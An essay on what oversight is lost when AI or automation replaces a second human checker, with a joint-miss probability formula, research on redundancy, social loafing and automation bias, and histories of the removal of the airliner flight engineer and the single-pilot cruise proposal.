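# What Oversight Is Lost When AI Replaces a Second Human Checker

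## What a second checker does, and when two checks beat one

After a street collection, a charity has to count the cash in its boxes. The Fundraising Regulator's *Processing donations*, part of a British code for charities, calls for two unrelated people to count and record the cash wherever possible. If the first person miscounts a bag, the second may notice. Neither can easily pocket a note while the other is there, which is presumably why they should be unrelated. The Charity Commission's *Checklist for reviewing your charity's internal financial controls* extends the idea to every transaction by splitting financial duties between people.

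The other person at the counting table is a second checker, meaning someone whose job includes checking, watching or approving another person's work before it takes effect. Airliners carry a second pilot. Many breast-screening programmes have a second radiologist, some hospital drugs require a check by a second nurse, and software firms often require a second programmer to approve a change. Each of these people costs a salary, so once software becomes good at part of the checking, an organisation has reason to ask whether it still needs the person. Organisations usually decide by comparing how well the machine and the person find errors. That comparison leaves out the other things most second checkers do, and it doesn't show how well a pair will find errors together, which can be badly even when both members are good at it.

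### Six functions

*Independent detection* means finding errors that the first person missed. In some hospitals, one nurse calculates a dose and a second nurse calculates it again. Cymek (2024) mentions this practice, along with mammography and baggage screening, in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. The second calculation is useful only to the extent that the second nurse avoids the first nurse's errors.

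*Watching the colleague* means noticing that the first person is ill, tired, impaired or acting strangely. *Backup* means sharing the work when it piles up and taking over when the first person cannot continue. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of US Navy navigators, whose workloads the Navy keeps light enough for them to monitor and assist one another. A navigator might notice that a shipmate has stopped making sense and take over the shipmate's bearings. Both depend on spare time, which is an obvious target for cost cuts.

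*Required consent* means that two people must agree to a consequential step, and both answer for it. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes this "two-man rule" as routine for people who handle nuclear weapons, and adds that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three people. The rule exists for cases where one insider could cause a catastrophe, so it protects against malice as much as against mistakes.

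*Joint judgement* means that the first person has to explain a decision and hear alternatives. A surgeon who has to tell a colleague why an operation cannot wait until morning may realize while explaining that it can wait. This is useful even when no one has made an error yet. *Shared knowledge* means that more than one person understands the work, and less experienced people learn it. The Navy spreads knowledge of the job across the navigation team, so the team can still work out the ship's position when one sailor is absent.

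Suppose a machine replaces the second person and only inspects finished work. It can provide independent detection, and may well do so better than the person did. It can also hold a step back until the work passes, which is the blocking half of required consent. But nobody can hold the machine responsible afterwards, so the first person answers alone. The machine cannot perform the remaining four functions. It cannot tell from a correct dose chart that the nurse who filled it in is about to faint. It cannot take over the work, and it inspects the work too late to discuss the decisions behind it. It also leaves each item without a second person who has understood it.

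A machine that does more than inspect may perform more of the six functions. An autopilot takes over part of the flying, and a chatbot can at least ask for reasons before a decision. A second person doesn't perform all six functions just by being present. A colleague who signs without reading detects nothing and consents only in form, so little oversight is lost when a machine replaces them.

### The chance that both checkers miss

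Independent detection is the function of a second checker whose benefit can be calculated. In Cymek's textbook example, one person spots 70% of faulty components. A second person of equal skill, working independently, brings the total to 91%, because only 9% (30% of 30%) get past both. A third brings it to 97.3%. But if the checkers tend to overlook the same components, multiplying their miss rates overestimates how many faults they catch.

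Error correlation is the measure of how far two checkers tend to miss the same things. It starts at 0 for unrelated misses and rises from there. With it, the chance that both checkers miss an error is:

P(both miss) = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Here p1 is the first checker's miss rate, the share of errors that checker overlooks, and p2 is the second checker's. The product p1·p2 is the share that would slip past both if their misses were unrelated, and r is the error correlation. The square root is the product of the two checkers' standard deviations, because p(1−p) is the variance of an event that happens with probability p. Multiplying it by r gives the share of errors that both miss beyond what coincidence would produce. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the same formula to an AI system and the AI auditor that inspects it.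 They point out that when two checkers have the same miss rate and a correlation of 1, the formula reduces to that miss rate, so the second check adds nothing.

If two people each miss 20% of errors and r = 0.2, the product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Multiplying the square root by r gives 0.032. Adding the product gives 0.072, so 7.2% of errors get past both people.

Then an organisation replaces one of them with an AI that misses 10%, half as many. The product drops to 0.02 and the square root to 0.12. If the correlation stays at 0.2, the new pair misses 0.02 + 0.024, or 4.4%, a clear improvement. If the correlation is 0.5, the new pair misses 0.02 + 0.06, or 8%, so more errors get through than before, even though the AI misses fewer than the person it replaced.

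A second check matters only for errors the first person missed. The AI at r = 0.5 catches more errors overall than the old colleague did (90% against 80%), but fewer of the ones the first person missed (60% against 64%). Its higher overall rate comes from errors the first person also catches.

With these miss rates, the two pairs miss equally many errors at a correlation of about 0.43. A pair cannot miss more errors than its better member would alone, so the human-AI pair misses at most 10%, whatever the correlation. An AI that missed fewer than 7.2% by itself therefore could not make detection worse. The replacement is risky when the AI misses fewer errors than the person it replaces but more than the two people together.

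### Where error correlation comes from

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never meet. Suppose that four in five errors are easy, and each checker misses 11% of those. The rest are hard, and each checker misses 56% of those, so each misses 20% of errors overall. On any particular error, whether one checker misses it has no effect on the other's chance of missing it. Yet about 1% of the easy errors and 31% of the hard ones get past both checkers. That is 7.2% of all errors, the same figure as for r = 0.2 above.

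Ghanem and Al-Bander recount a software experiment in which Knight and Leveson examined twenty-seven versions of a program that different people had written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, explained this with the theory that some inputs are hard for everybody.

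Two checks can also fail together because they share parts. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up. According to Downer, its guidance software had produced a number too big for the system to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which produced the same number and shut down too. Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that come from such common causes the beta factor. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's version of the model, a correlation of 0.2 between two checkers who each miss 20% corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.24, so about a quarter of each checker's misses would have a shared cause. People who use one AI model to review another's code have the same worry. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes two models from one family as "two samples from the same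 prior".

A person and an AI model share no software, so Ghanem and Al-Bander attribute any remaining correlation between them to difficulty. Difficulty may not be the only cause when the model learned from examples that people labelled, since the labels can carry people's blind spots. Still, there is some evidence that people and models fail differently. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. The correlation between people's correctness and each model's was 0.26 to 0.34, well below the correlations among the models. With those values, the human-AI pair in the worked example misses between 5.1% and 6.1%, less than the two-person pair. However, detecting faked images is very different from checking drug doses, and the correlation may not carry over from one task to the other.

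Measuring r requires a set of items whose true answers are known. Both checkers go through the same items, and the analyst compares how often both are wrong with the product of their separate error rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this for two programs that detect AI-written text. On 1.77 million English pages by human writers, where every flag is a false alarm, both programs flagged the same 5,278 pages, against 5,422 expected by chance, so their false alarms were unrelated. On text that did involve AI, their misses had a correlation of 0.27 on one test set and 0.18 on another. An organisation that plans to replace a person needs to know the correlation between the two checkers' misses on the kind of errors its own staff make. This can't be calculated from separate accuracy scores for the person and the machine.

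### The case against redundancy

Engineers value redundancy, which means having spare components. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, challenged the assumption that redundancy is also good when the spares are people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the three ways he thought this could happen.

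One risk of adding a component is a common-mode error, a single fault that takes out everything at once. Downer gives the example of an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. On these figures, the chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine and 2.8% with two, but it rises to 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four because each added engine is one more that can explode. Adding a guard carries a similar risk, since the new recruit may work for the attackers.

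Downer adds that backups increase complexity, because a backup needs a further mechanism to recognise a failure and switch over. That mechanism can fail too, and a backup for it would need a switching mechanism of its own. Pairs of checkers have a milder version of this problem, since a third person has to decide who is right when they disagree, and that person can also make mistakes.

Sagan calls his second mechanism social shirking. Unlike redundant engines, two guards are aware of each other, and each may relax in the belief that the other will make up for it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, connects this with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but even diligent reviewers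 would have missed the switches if they had all trusted the same drawing.

The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. The night before the launch, managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, at first supported a delay because of the cold. When a NASA official reminded them that each primary O-ring, a seal in the booster joint, had a secondary one behind it, they changed their minds, although the cold had stiffened both.

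In reply, Bunn accepted that guards affect one another and asked by how much. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness, and the collapse disappeared. If they keep 95%, the whole force soon approaches full effectiveness and stays there. Bunn wrote that no public data could settle which curve is right, though mock attacks on nuclear plants could provide some. Bunn also listed ways in which adding guards can improve security. Guards may run if they think they are hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force has enough people to apply a two-man rule.

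This dispute matters less for a second checker than for a sixth guard. Even by Sagan's figures, two guards who each stop 60% of attacks will together stop 84%, while one guard working alone stops 75%. The total starts to fall only when a third guard is added.

In another reply to Sagan, *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three mechanisms in a guard force. Common-mode error made the system backfire and shirking made the backfire worse, but overcompensation did not cause one by itself. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, not whether real guards behave that way. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Apostolakis doubted whether an extra guard counts as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. The same doubt applies to many second checkers. A colleague who watches, advises and takes over is doing a different job from the first person,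 so the mathematics of spare parts does not cover it.

### Social loafing

Psychologists have run experiments for over a century on how much people shirk. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, trace it to the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who had people pull on a rope. If one person pulled with a force of 100, two together managed about 180. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the shortfall came only from people pulling at slightly different moments. They blindfolded people who were pulling alone and told them they had teammates, and these people still pulled less hard.

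Experiments that resemble inspection more closely than rope-pulling does give more favorable results for a second checker. Cymek had people search 320 images for a hidden letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. In the first experiment, the partners worked one after the other without seeing each other's marks, and they did not loaf. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, more than the 65% expected from two independent solo searchers. Part of that surplus arose because partners individually found slightly more than people working alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair over the whole session against 1.6 for a single searcher.

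In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted them to be correct for three blocks of images and absent in the fourth, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6, so much of the gap between first and second inspectors comes from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone. When the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine remaining targets, close to the 3.21 that people found alone, and pairs found about twice as many as people working alone.

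Other studies do find loafing. Cymek cites a document-checking study in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a poor one. In a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring an automated system at the same time cut back so much that together they checked no more of its decisions than one person alone. The two experiments suggest that people keep up their effort better when they work separately and can't see each other's results.

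Teams can also raise effort. In Karau and Williams's 1993 meta-analysis, more than a fifth of the reported effects were in that direction. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swims in individual and relay races and found evidence of gains. Schimmel and Daniel list conditions that reduce loafing, chiefly that others can identify and judge each person's contribution and that the task seems to matter. A signature on a drug chart helps to make each checker's contribution identifiable.

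A diligent person alone misses 20%. By the joint-miss formula, two people with a correlation of 0.2 do worse than that only if loafing raises both their individual miss rates above about 39%, nearly double. The chemical plant suggests this is possible, but moderate loafing reduces the benefit of a second checker without eliminating it.

### Automation bias

When the other checker is a machine, a related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's verdict or to stop looking because it raised no alarm. Researchers have studied it in aircrews in particular. It overlaps with loafing, but a person can show it just by trusting the machine, without any thought of sharing the work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) gave people circuit boards that a robot had already inspected, to find out whether they would loaf with a robot as they do with a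 human partner. Cymek's later paper notes that recent research suggests loafing can occur in human-robot teams. In the formula, automation bias raises the person's miss rate. It also raises the error correlation, because the person stops looking for exactly the errors the machine missed. In the worked example, the human-AI pair missed 4.4% at a correlation of 0.2. If the person stops looking wherever the AI raises no alarm, the pair misses 10%, the same as the AI alone, and the person can only dismiss its false alarms.

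## The removal of the flight engineer from airliners

The flight engineer sat behind an airliner's two pilots and looked after its engines, fuel and other systems. In 1980, about three-quarters of the American airline fleet still had a third crew member in the cockpit. New airliners have since dropped the position because automation took over most of the engineer's panel. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) examined the change for President Reagan after an on-and-off dispute of more than thirty years. The cockpit still had a second checker without the engineer, since one pilot (the pilot flying) controls the aircraft while the other (the pilot monitoring) watches, communicates and cross-checks.

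### From mechanic to lookout

The first flight engineers were mechanics. FAA's *World* (1981), the staff magazine of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the job to Pan American Airways, which in 1933 began carrying a mechanic in Latin America because airfields there had few repair facilities. On the airline's Boeing 314 flying boats, the engineer could work on the engines in flight. TWA gave the job a different purpose in 1940, when it put an engineer on the Boeing 307 to take over manual tasks from the pilots.

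The number of these tasks kept growing. After the Second World War, pilots pointed out that the two-engine DC-3 had 188 instruments, levers and switches that needed their attention, while the four-engine DC-6 had 445. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but the engineer was responsible for 395 of them, which left the pilots with 234.

Redesigning the cockpit also reduced the pilots' load. When Douglas built the DC-9 for two pilots in the 1960s, it put the flight controls within reach of either pilot and the indicators within view of both, and it simplified the underlying systems. For a later version, the DC-9-80, the FAA counted ten changes that reduced the workload. Nine of them eliminated tasks the pilots used to do. The tenth combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and related equipment into one digital system with two computers, either of which could run the entire system. It flew the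 aircraft in the mode the pilots selected, but they still had to monitor it.

Boeing planned to go further with its 757 and 767. It told the Task Force that automatic systems would operate and monitor the aircraft's equipment more reliably than a third person could. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, replied that much of the engineer's work would move to the pilots, and that some information from the engineer's panel would no longer be continuously in view.

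### Thirty years of argument

In 1939, the directors of the pilots' union ALPA called for three pilots on all aircraft over 25,000 pounds, according to the union's own history. After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. On that board's recommendation, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, held hearings. In 1948 it required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners of more than 80,000 pounds.

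Weight is a poor guide to how hard a cockpit is to manage. The limit also exempted the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of the crashes. American Airlines protested that an engineer would have nothing to do on a DC-6, which had no engineer's station, only a spare seat between the pilots. The Board had introduced the rule months earlier to relieve pilots of mechanical work, but it now defended the rule by answering that an engineer in the spare seat would still provide an extra pair of eyes.

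The Board did not say whether engineers should be pilots or mechanics, so two unions fought over the job. Time's *Flights Canceled* reported that flight engineers at Eastern Air Lines walked out in a disagreement over the makeup of jet crews. Several airlines placated both unions by carrying three pilots and an engineer. According to the FAA magazine, the fourth crew member had no meaningful duties and became known as the "featherbird". Eliminating the fourth position took nearly six years and a presidential commission.

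In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a rule based on workload. Manufacturers had to show that their proposed crew was sufficient for safe operation, and the FAA approved the DC-9 and later the Boeing 737 for two pilots. ALPA resisted, and labour arbitrators required several airlines to carry a third pilot on their 737s. United flew the 737 with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Wien Air Alaska's pilots struck over crew size and other issues for 653 days, according to ALPA's *Legislative and Political Report*. The strike ended in 1979 with a two-person crew.

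When the FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980, ALPA threatened a one-day national stoppage for the following March. Its codename was "Operation USA", according to ALPA's *The Trials of J.J. O'Donnell* (2022). The new Reagan administration promised an independent review, and the union's president agreed to accept the result. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, chaired the Task Force, which had 120 days to complete the review. Its other members were Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

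Both sides had money at stake. A third crew member could cost an airline about $200,000 a year for each aircraft, and smaller crews meant fewer jobs for pilots. The Task Force still thought both sides were sincere about safety. It noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not.

### The two cases in 1981

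The unions argued that a third person added a safety margin when work piled up, for example when a system failed during an approach in heavy traffic. They did not usually claim that two pilots were unsafe. Averages can easily hide such peaks in workload. Douglas had measured workload mainly by adding up the time each physical action took and comparing it with the time available, which left out thinking. Douglas and FAA pilots also flew the DC-9-80 over typical airline routes with simulated failures and rated the workload. ALPA noted that these pilots made numerous errors even though the workload was never high.

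The Task Force accepted that the methods had weaknesses but considered them the best available. It was more critical of ALPA's own comparison, which counted the duties in aircraft manuals. Many of those duties came before takeoff or after landing, when a crew can usually take its time.

Manufacturers and airlines argued that a third person in an automated cockpit would get bored and chat, and that two people coordinate more closely and check each other better than three. The first argument resembles Sagan's warning that extra guards may relax, but adds that the extra person would distract the others. The Task Force found that research on small groups did not show any particular size to be best, and that few of the groups studied resembled a cockpit crew with a captain in command. It still concluded, partly from accident and incident reports, that larger crews are harder to integrate.

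The two sides agreed that distractions were a problem. The unions wanted the third person to handle calls from the cabin and the airline so that the pilots could fly, while the manufacturers and airlines wanted to keep the calls out of the cockpit. The Task Force preferred the second solution, and the FAA had already proposed banning nonessential duties and conversation during critical phases of flight. Such a ban would deal with announcements and meals, but not with a system failure that both pilots stop to investigate.

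The unions also doubted that the automation was reliable. An airline may dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of order, so two pilots might have to fly without the devices that had justified leaving out the engineer. The manufacturers pointed to duplicate systems and favourable failure rates. McLucas and colleagues found no reason to expect the new equipment to be less reliable than the old, but they recommended that the FAA test combinations of failures when it decided on crew size.

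The Task Force found 59 cases between 1971 and 1980 in which a crew member became incapacitated in flight, 49 of them in three-person crews and 10 in two-person crews. Per flight hour, the rate was 1.3 times as high in the larger crews, which is unsurprising because they had 1.5 times as many people who could fall ill. The unions were concerned that after one person fell ill, a crew of two would have only one person left, while a crew of three would have two. The manufacturers replied that the remaining pilot in a two-person cockpit can reach everything, whereas a pilot whose engineer collapses may have to leave the controls to work the engineer's panel.

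No known incapacitation had led to a fatal accident on a scheduled American airline, but only ten of the cases involved two-person crews. With no fatal accidents in ten cases, the true risk per case could still be as high as about one in four.

### What the accident counts could show

The FAA compared accident rates for five types of jet in 1978 and updated the study in 1981. The FAA left out accidents in which the crew could not have played a part, and found a significantly lower rate for two-person crews than for three-person crews. When the Task Force applied the FAA's criteria to the same accidents, it excluded 50 more. The two-person rate was then slightly higher than the three-person rate, but the difference was not significant.

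Boeing compared accidents worldwide and also found that two-person crews did significantly better, whether it counted all accidents, fatal ones or those that destroyed the aircraft. The Task Force had no serious objection to Boeing's data, but it argued that a different number of people would not necessarily have avoided the accidents that three-person crews had. In many cases, only the pilot at the controls had time to act.

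ALPA complained that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had higher accident rates. In its own comparison, ALPA then added propeller-driven aircraft to the two-person group, which made two-person crews look worse. The Task Force rejected that comparison as well.

For its own study, the Task Force collected all 230 accidents to scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It classed 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a probable cause or factor. It published these rates:

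| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |

Two-person crews had 16% fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews, but 65% more per flight hour. The two comparisons differ because two-person crews flew shorter flights. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives an average flight time of about 55 minutes for two-person crews and 1 hour 48 minutes for three-person crews. Crew-related accidents happened most often during takeoff and landing, and a flight has one of each however long it lasts. A longer flight mostly adds cruising time, when little goes wrong, so it lowers the rate per hour.

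Departures are therefore the fairer denominator for crew-related accidents, as the Task Force argued. They are less suitable for accidents that can happen at any time on a long flight. The large difference in total accidents per departure came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, and it was no longer significant when the Task Force divided by hours.

The Task Force did not print the number of accidents in each group, but its rates and totals imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. Counts this small vary a good deal by chance. The relative uncertainty in the ratio of the two rates is roughly:

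√(1/23 + 1/51) ≈ 0.25

The ratio of the two-person to the three-person rate of crew-related accidents per departure is 1.46/1.73 = 0.84. Dividing and multiplying this ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.25), or about 1.64, gives a 95% range of 0.52 to 1.38. Two-person crews could therefore have had about half as many crew-related accidents per departure as three-person crews, or 38% more. If the true three-person rate was 1.73, the two-person rate would have had to be about 75% higher for a comparison of this size to have a four-in-five chance of finding a significant difference.

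Per flight hour, the same calculation gives a range of about 1.0 to 2.7, which is close to a significant disadvantage for two-person crews. This is some reason to be cautious about the choice of denominator, even though departures are the better one.

Two-person crews also flew different kinds of aircraft, mostly separate from those flown by three-person crews. The two-person group consisted of twin-engine jets on short routes, while the three-person group included aircraft as large as the 747. The 737 offered a cleaner comparison because airlines flew it with both crew sizes. The Task Force found no significant difference there either, but three-person 737s made only about a tenth of twin-jet departures late in the decade, so there must have been few accidents to compare.

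### Altitude errors, near-collisions and missed warnings

Errors that do not end in an accident are far more common, and they gave the unions their strongest evidence. Pilots and controllers could voluntarily report hazards, including their own mistakes, to NASA. ALPA found in these reports that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude significantly more often per departure than three-person crews. The Task Force checked this using 282 altitude deviations from about two years. The reports did not record crew size, so Task Force staff worked it out from the descriptions where they could and divided the rest between the two crew sizes in proportion to departures. They reached the same result as ALPA and also found that two-person crews reported more problems with distraction.

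The Task Force was right not to treat the reports as conclusive, because these were rates of reported errors, and some pilots may have been more willing to report a mistake while their union was fighting over crew size. It also argued that the difference did not show up in accident rates. That argument is weak because few altitude errors end in an accident, so crews could make noticeably more of them without any visible effect on the total of 74 accidents in ten years.

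The dispute over a third crew member went back to a 1969 study by United Air Lines and ALPA. The observers were 737 pilots, and the third crew member noticed significantly more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot. The Task Force was unconvinced because everyone in the cockpit had an interest in the outcome. A third crew member who wants to keep the position has a reason to look hard, and the pilots have a reason to let him speak first.

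The Task Force therefore turned to near-collisions that three-person crews had reported and had seen in time to take evasive action. The third member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of them. If all three had been equally good lookouts, each would have been first about a third of the time, so the third member did well for someone with a restricted view. But as with any second check, the third member's value depends on how often the others would have missed the aircraft altogether. If a pilot would have seen it two seconds later, the third member may have made no difference. In other cases those two seconds might have been decisive, and these cases cannot be told apart from the reports.

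Three-person crews reported 25.2 near-collisions per million departures, against 15.1 for two-person crews. The order reversed again per flight hour, with 15.2 for three-person crews and 16.0 for two-person crews. These figures are hard to interpret because crews can report only what they notice, so a crew with a better lookout might report more near-collisions while having fewer. Actual collisions were too rare to settle the comparison. Over thirteen years, the Task Force counted five aircraft with two-person crews and six with three-person crews that were involved in collisions, excluding one that had an extra captain on board.

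The evidence against the third crew member came from a study of 17 approach and landing accidents by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Twelve of the aircraft had three-person crews, and the third member alerted the pilot that the approach was going wrong in only two of them. The study shows that a third member can fail to speak up during a bad approach, but not how often this happens, because it includes only approaches that ended in accidents. When a third member spoke up and the pilot corrected the error, there was usually no accident, so the study would have missed the flight.

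The near-collision figures have the opposite bias, because they include only cases where somebody saw the danger in time. A fair estimate would need to count all the approaches that started to go wrong and all the aircraft that came too close, including those nobody noticed.

Speaking up can also do harm. A callout helps only if it is correct and the pilots know how to respond to it. In recommendations apparently based on the same study, the NTSB (1976) described approaches in which someone called out that the runway or ground was in sight and the crew then abandoned its instrument procedures too early.

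### From "indistinguishable" to "at least as safe"

McLucas and colleagues wrote that the safety records of two- and three-person crews were "statistically indistinguishable", and "therefore" judged crews of two to be at least as safe. This does not follow, because failing to find a difference is evidence of safety only to the extent that the study would have detected one, and this study could easily have missed an increase of a third in risk.

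To show that a two-person crew is at least as safe as a three-person crew, a researcher has to decide how much extra risk is small enough to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 10% and the two crew sizes are in fact equally safe. By the formula above, ruling out a larger increase would take about 1,700 crew-related accidents, divided equally between the two crew sizes. At the rate of the 1970s, that many accidents would take some 230 years to occur.

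This is a general difficulty with accident rates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* points out that accidents are so rare that accident rates have to cover a long period, which makes them insensitive to recent changes.

The unions had proposed comparing crews of two and three by having them fly the same difficult scenarios in a full simulator. The Task Force refused, partly because it thought crews differed too much in training, experience and personality for any practical experiment to isolate the effect of crew size. That may have been correct in 1981, but if so, nobody could show that removing the third person had no effect.

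The Task Force relied partly on a better argument. The law required a crew large enough for safe operation, so the FAA did not have to compare a crew of two with a crew of three. Two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures with a low accident rate, which supports the conclusion that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely. Crew-related accidents happened on about one or two flights in a million, so any benefit from a third person must have been small in absolute terms. This record does not support the stronger claim that a third person would bring no benefit.

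The outcome depended largely on who had the burden of proof. The unions lost in July 1981 because they could not show that a third crew member made flights safer. Regulators apply an equivalent level of safety test to later proposals, which puts the burden on whoever wants to remove a crew member.

ALPA kept its promise to accept the verdict, and in August United's pilots agreed to fly the 737 with a crew of two. *757/767 Flight Crew Interface* (Hancock, 1981), published the same month, still described both two- and three-person versions of Boeing's new jets, but the two-person version prevailed.

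### What took over the engineer's functions

Machines took over much of the independent detection of problems. The engineer had watched rows of gauges for abnormal readings. In a modern cockpit, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a central display shows the engine readings and alerts the crew. A computer can check every reading continuously, without the boredom that can distract a person, but it raises only the alarms its designers thought of. An engineer might notice an odd smell or a pattern that no designer had considered.

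Collision-avoidance equipment later replaced part of the flight engineer's lookout for other aircraft. Nine days before the Task Force reported, the FAA chose the Threat Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The simpler version warns pilots that another aircraft is too close, and the more advanced version also gives instructions to climb or descend. The FAA expected the two versions to be three and four years from production. Two-pilot jets had been flying since the mid-1960s, so for about two decades they had neither a third crew member to help watch for traffic nor this equipment.

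TCAS and a human lookout miss different aircraft. TCAS works through haze and glare, but it detects only aircraft that carry a transponder, a device that answers radar signals. In 1981 at most 30% of private and other general-aviation aircraft had one that reported altitude, and the Task Force urged the FAA to require them in busy airspace. In good visibility, a person can spot an aircraft that has no transponder. The errors of TCAS and a human lookout should therefore be only weakly correlated, which makes TCAS more useful to two pilots than a third person looking through the same haze.

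Once the engineer was gone, each pilot took over watching the other. The Task Force recommended that all airlines train crews to recognise a colleague who is only subtly incapacitated. Many airlines already had a rule that if one pilot fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, the other takes control. This works when one pilot is ill and the other is alert, but no third crew member is there to notice when both are tired or have misunderstood the same instruction.

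Removing the flight engineer left the crew with less backup. Two airline pilots, Davenport and Jensen, argued in *Fatigue Factor On Two-Man Crew* (1989) that when fatigue affects one of two pilots, the crew loses half its effectiveness and the other pilot's workload doubles. They also warned that automation had turned pilots into monitors, a job people do rather badly because they get bored and their attention lapses. Manufacturers had predicted that the engineer would be bored, but automation shifted some of that boredom to the pilots.

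Airlines tried to improve joint judgement through training. Courses in cockpit resource management taught crews to divide tasks, communicate and monitor one another, and crews practised whole flights with realistic problems in a simulator. This may have made two trained people better at discussing a decision than three untrained ones. Accident rates cannot settle that either. According to an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1990), a single accident can greatly change an airline's rate, so a fall in the rate does not prove that the training works.

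The Task Force recorded no arguments about required consent and few about shared knowledge. Yet at Delta and some other airlines, new pilots had started in the engineer's seat, where they watched two experienced colleagues fly, before becoming copilots and then captains. A two-person cockpit has no such seat, so a newcomer has to start as one of the two pilots. The Task Force recommended that copilots hold the same class of licence as captains and qualify on the aircraft type. This raises the standard that new copilots must meet when they start, but it doesn't replace the years of watching.

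Davenport and Jensen counted 39 two-pilot jets in 1965 and 2,457 at the end of 1983. Large airliners have steadily become safer over the decades, according to *Adaptive Cockpit Technology Roadmapping*. People often conclude that nothing was lost, and *Toward cockpit 3.0* states that crews shrank to two "without any loss of safety". The later record shows that two pilots can fly modern airliners with very few accidents, and it makes the unions' worst fears about overloaded crews and hostile skies look exaggerated.

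But engines, warning systems, air traffic control and training improved over the same period. Once all new types had two-person cockpits, no comparable group of three-person aircraft remained. The new equipment could have lowered the accident rate while the loss of the third person kept it from falling as far. We also cannot tell from the record what would happen with only one pilot, because when the engineer left, a second person remained to watch the first and take over. *Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022) reports that ALPA, which once fought for the third seat, now calls two pilots on the flight deck the most vital safety feature of any airliner.

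## The proposal to leave one pilot alone during cruise

On a long flight, an airliner spends hours in cruise with the autopilot engaged, and its two pilots often have little to do. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rests away from the controls. The two would still work together during takeoff, climb, descent and landing. Manufacturers are also interested in single-pilot operations, with no second pilot aboard, but regulators treat these as a later step.

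Manufacturers took the idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose rules require two pilots on every commercial jet. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be as safe.

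### How a rest segment would work

A segment can start only if the autopilot is on, the aircraft has no serious failures and the pilots expect no trouble from weather or airspace restrictions. The pilots first hold a briefing on the state of the aircraft, the route ahead, what the lone pilot should do if something fails, and the situation the other pilot should expect on returning. Zon and Roelen also want them to discuss in detail where they could divert and what the weather is like there.

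One pilot then goes to sleep, either in the cockpit or elsewhere in the aircraft, depending on the design. The segment lasts 120 to 150 minutes, including the time to wake up, recover and hold a second briefing. The other pilot flies, navigates and talks to air traffic control, work that two people normally share. This pilot has to keep a lap belt fastened throughout in case of turbulence, and cannot stand up to stretch or use the toilet.

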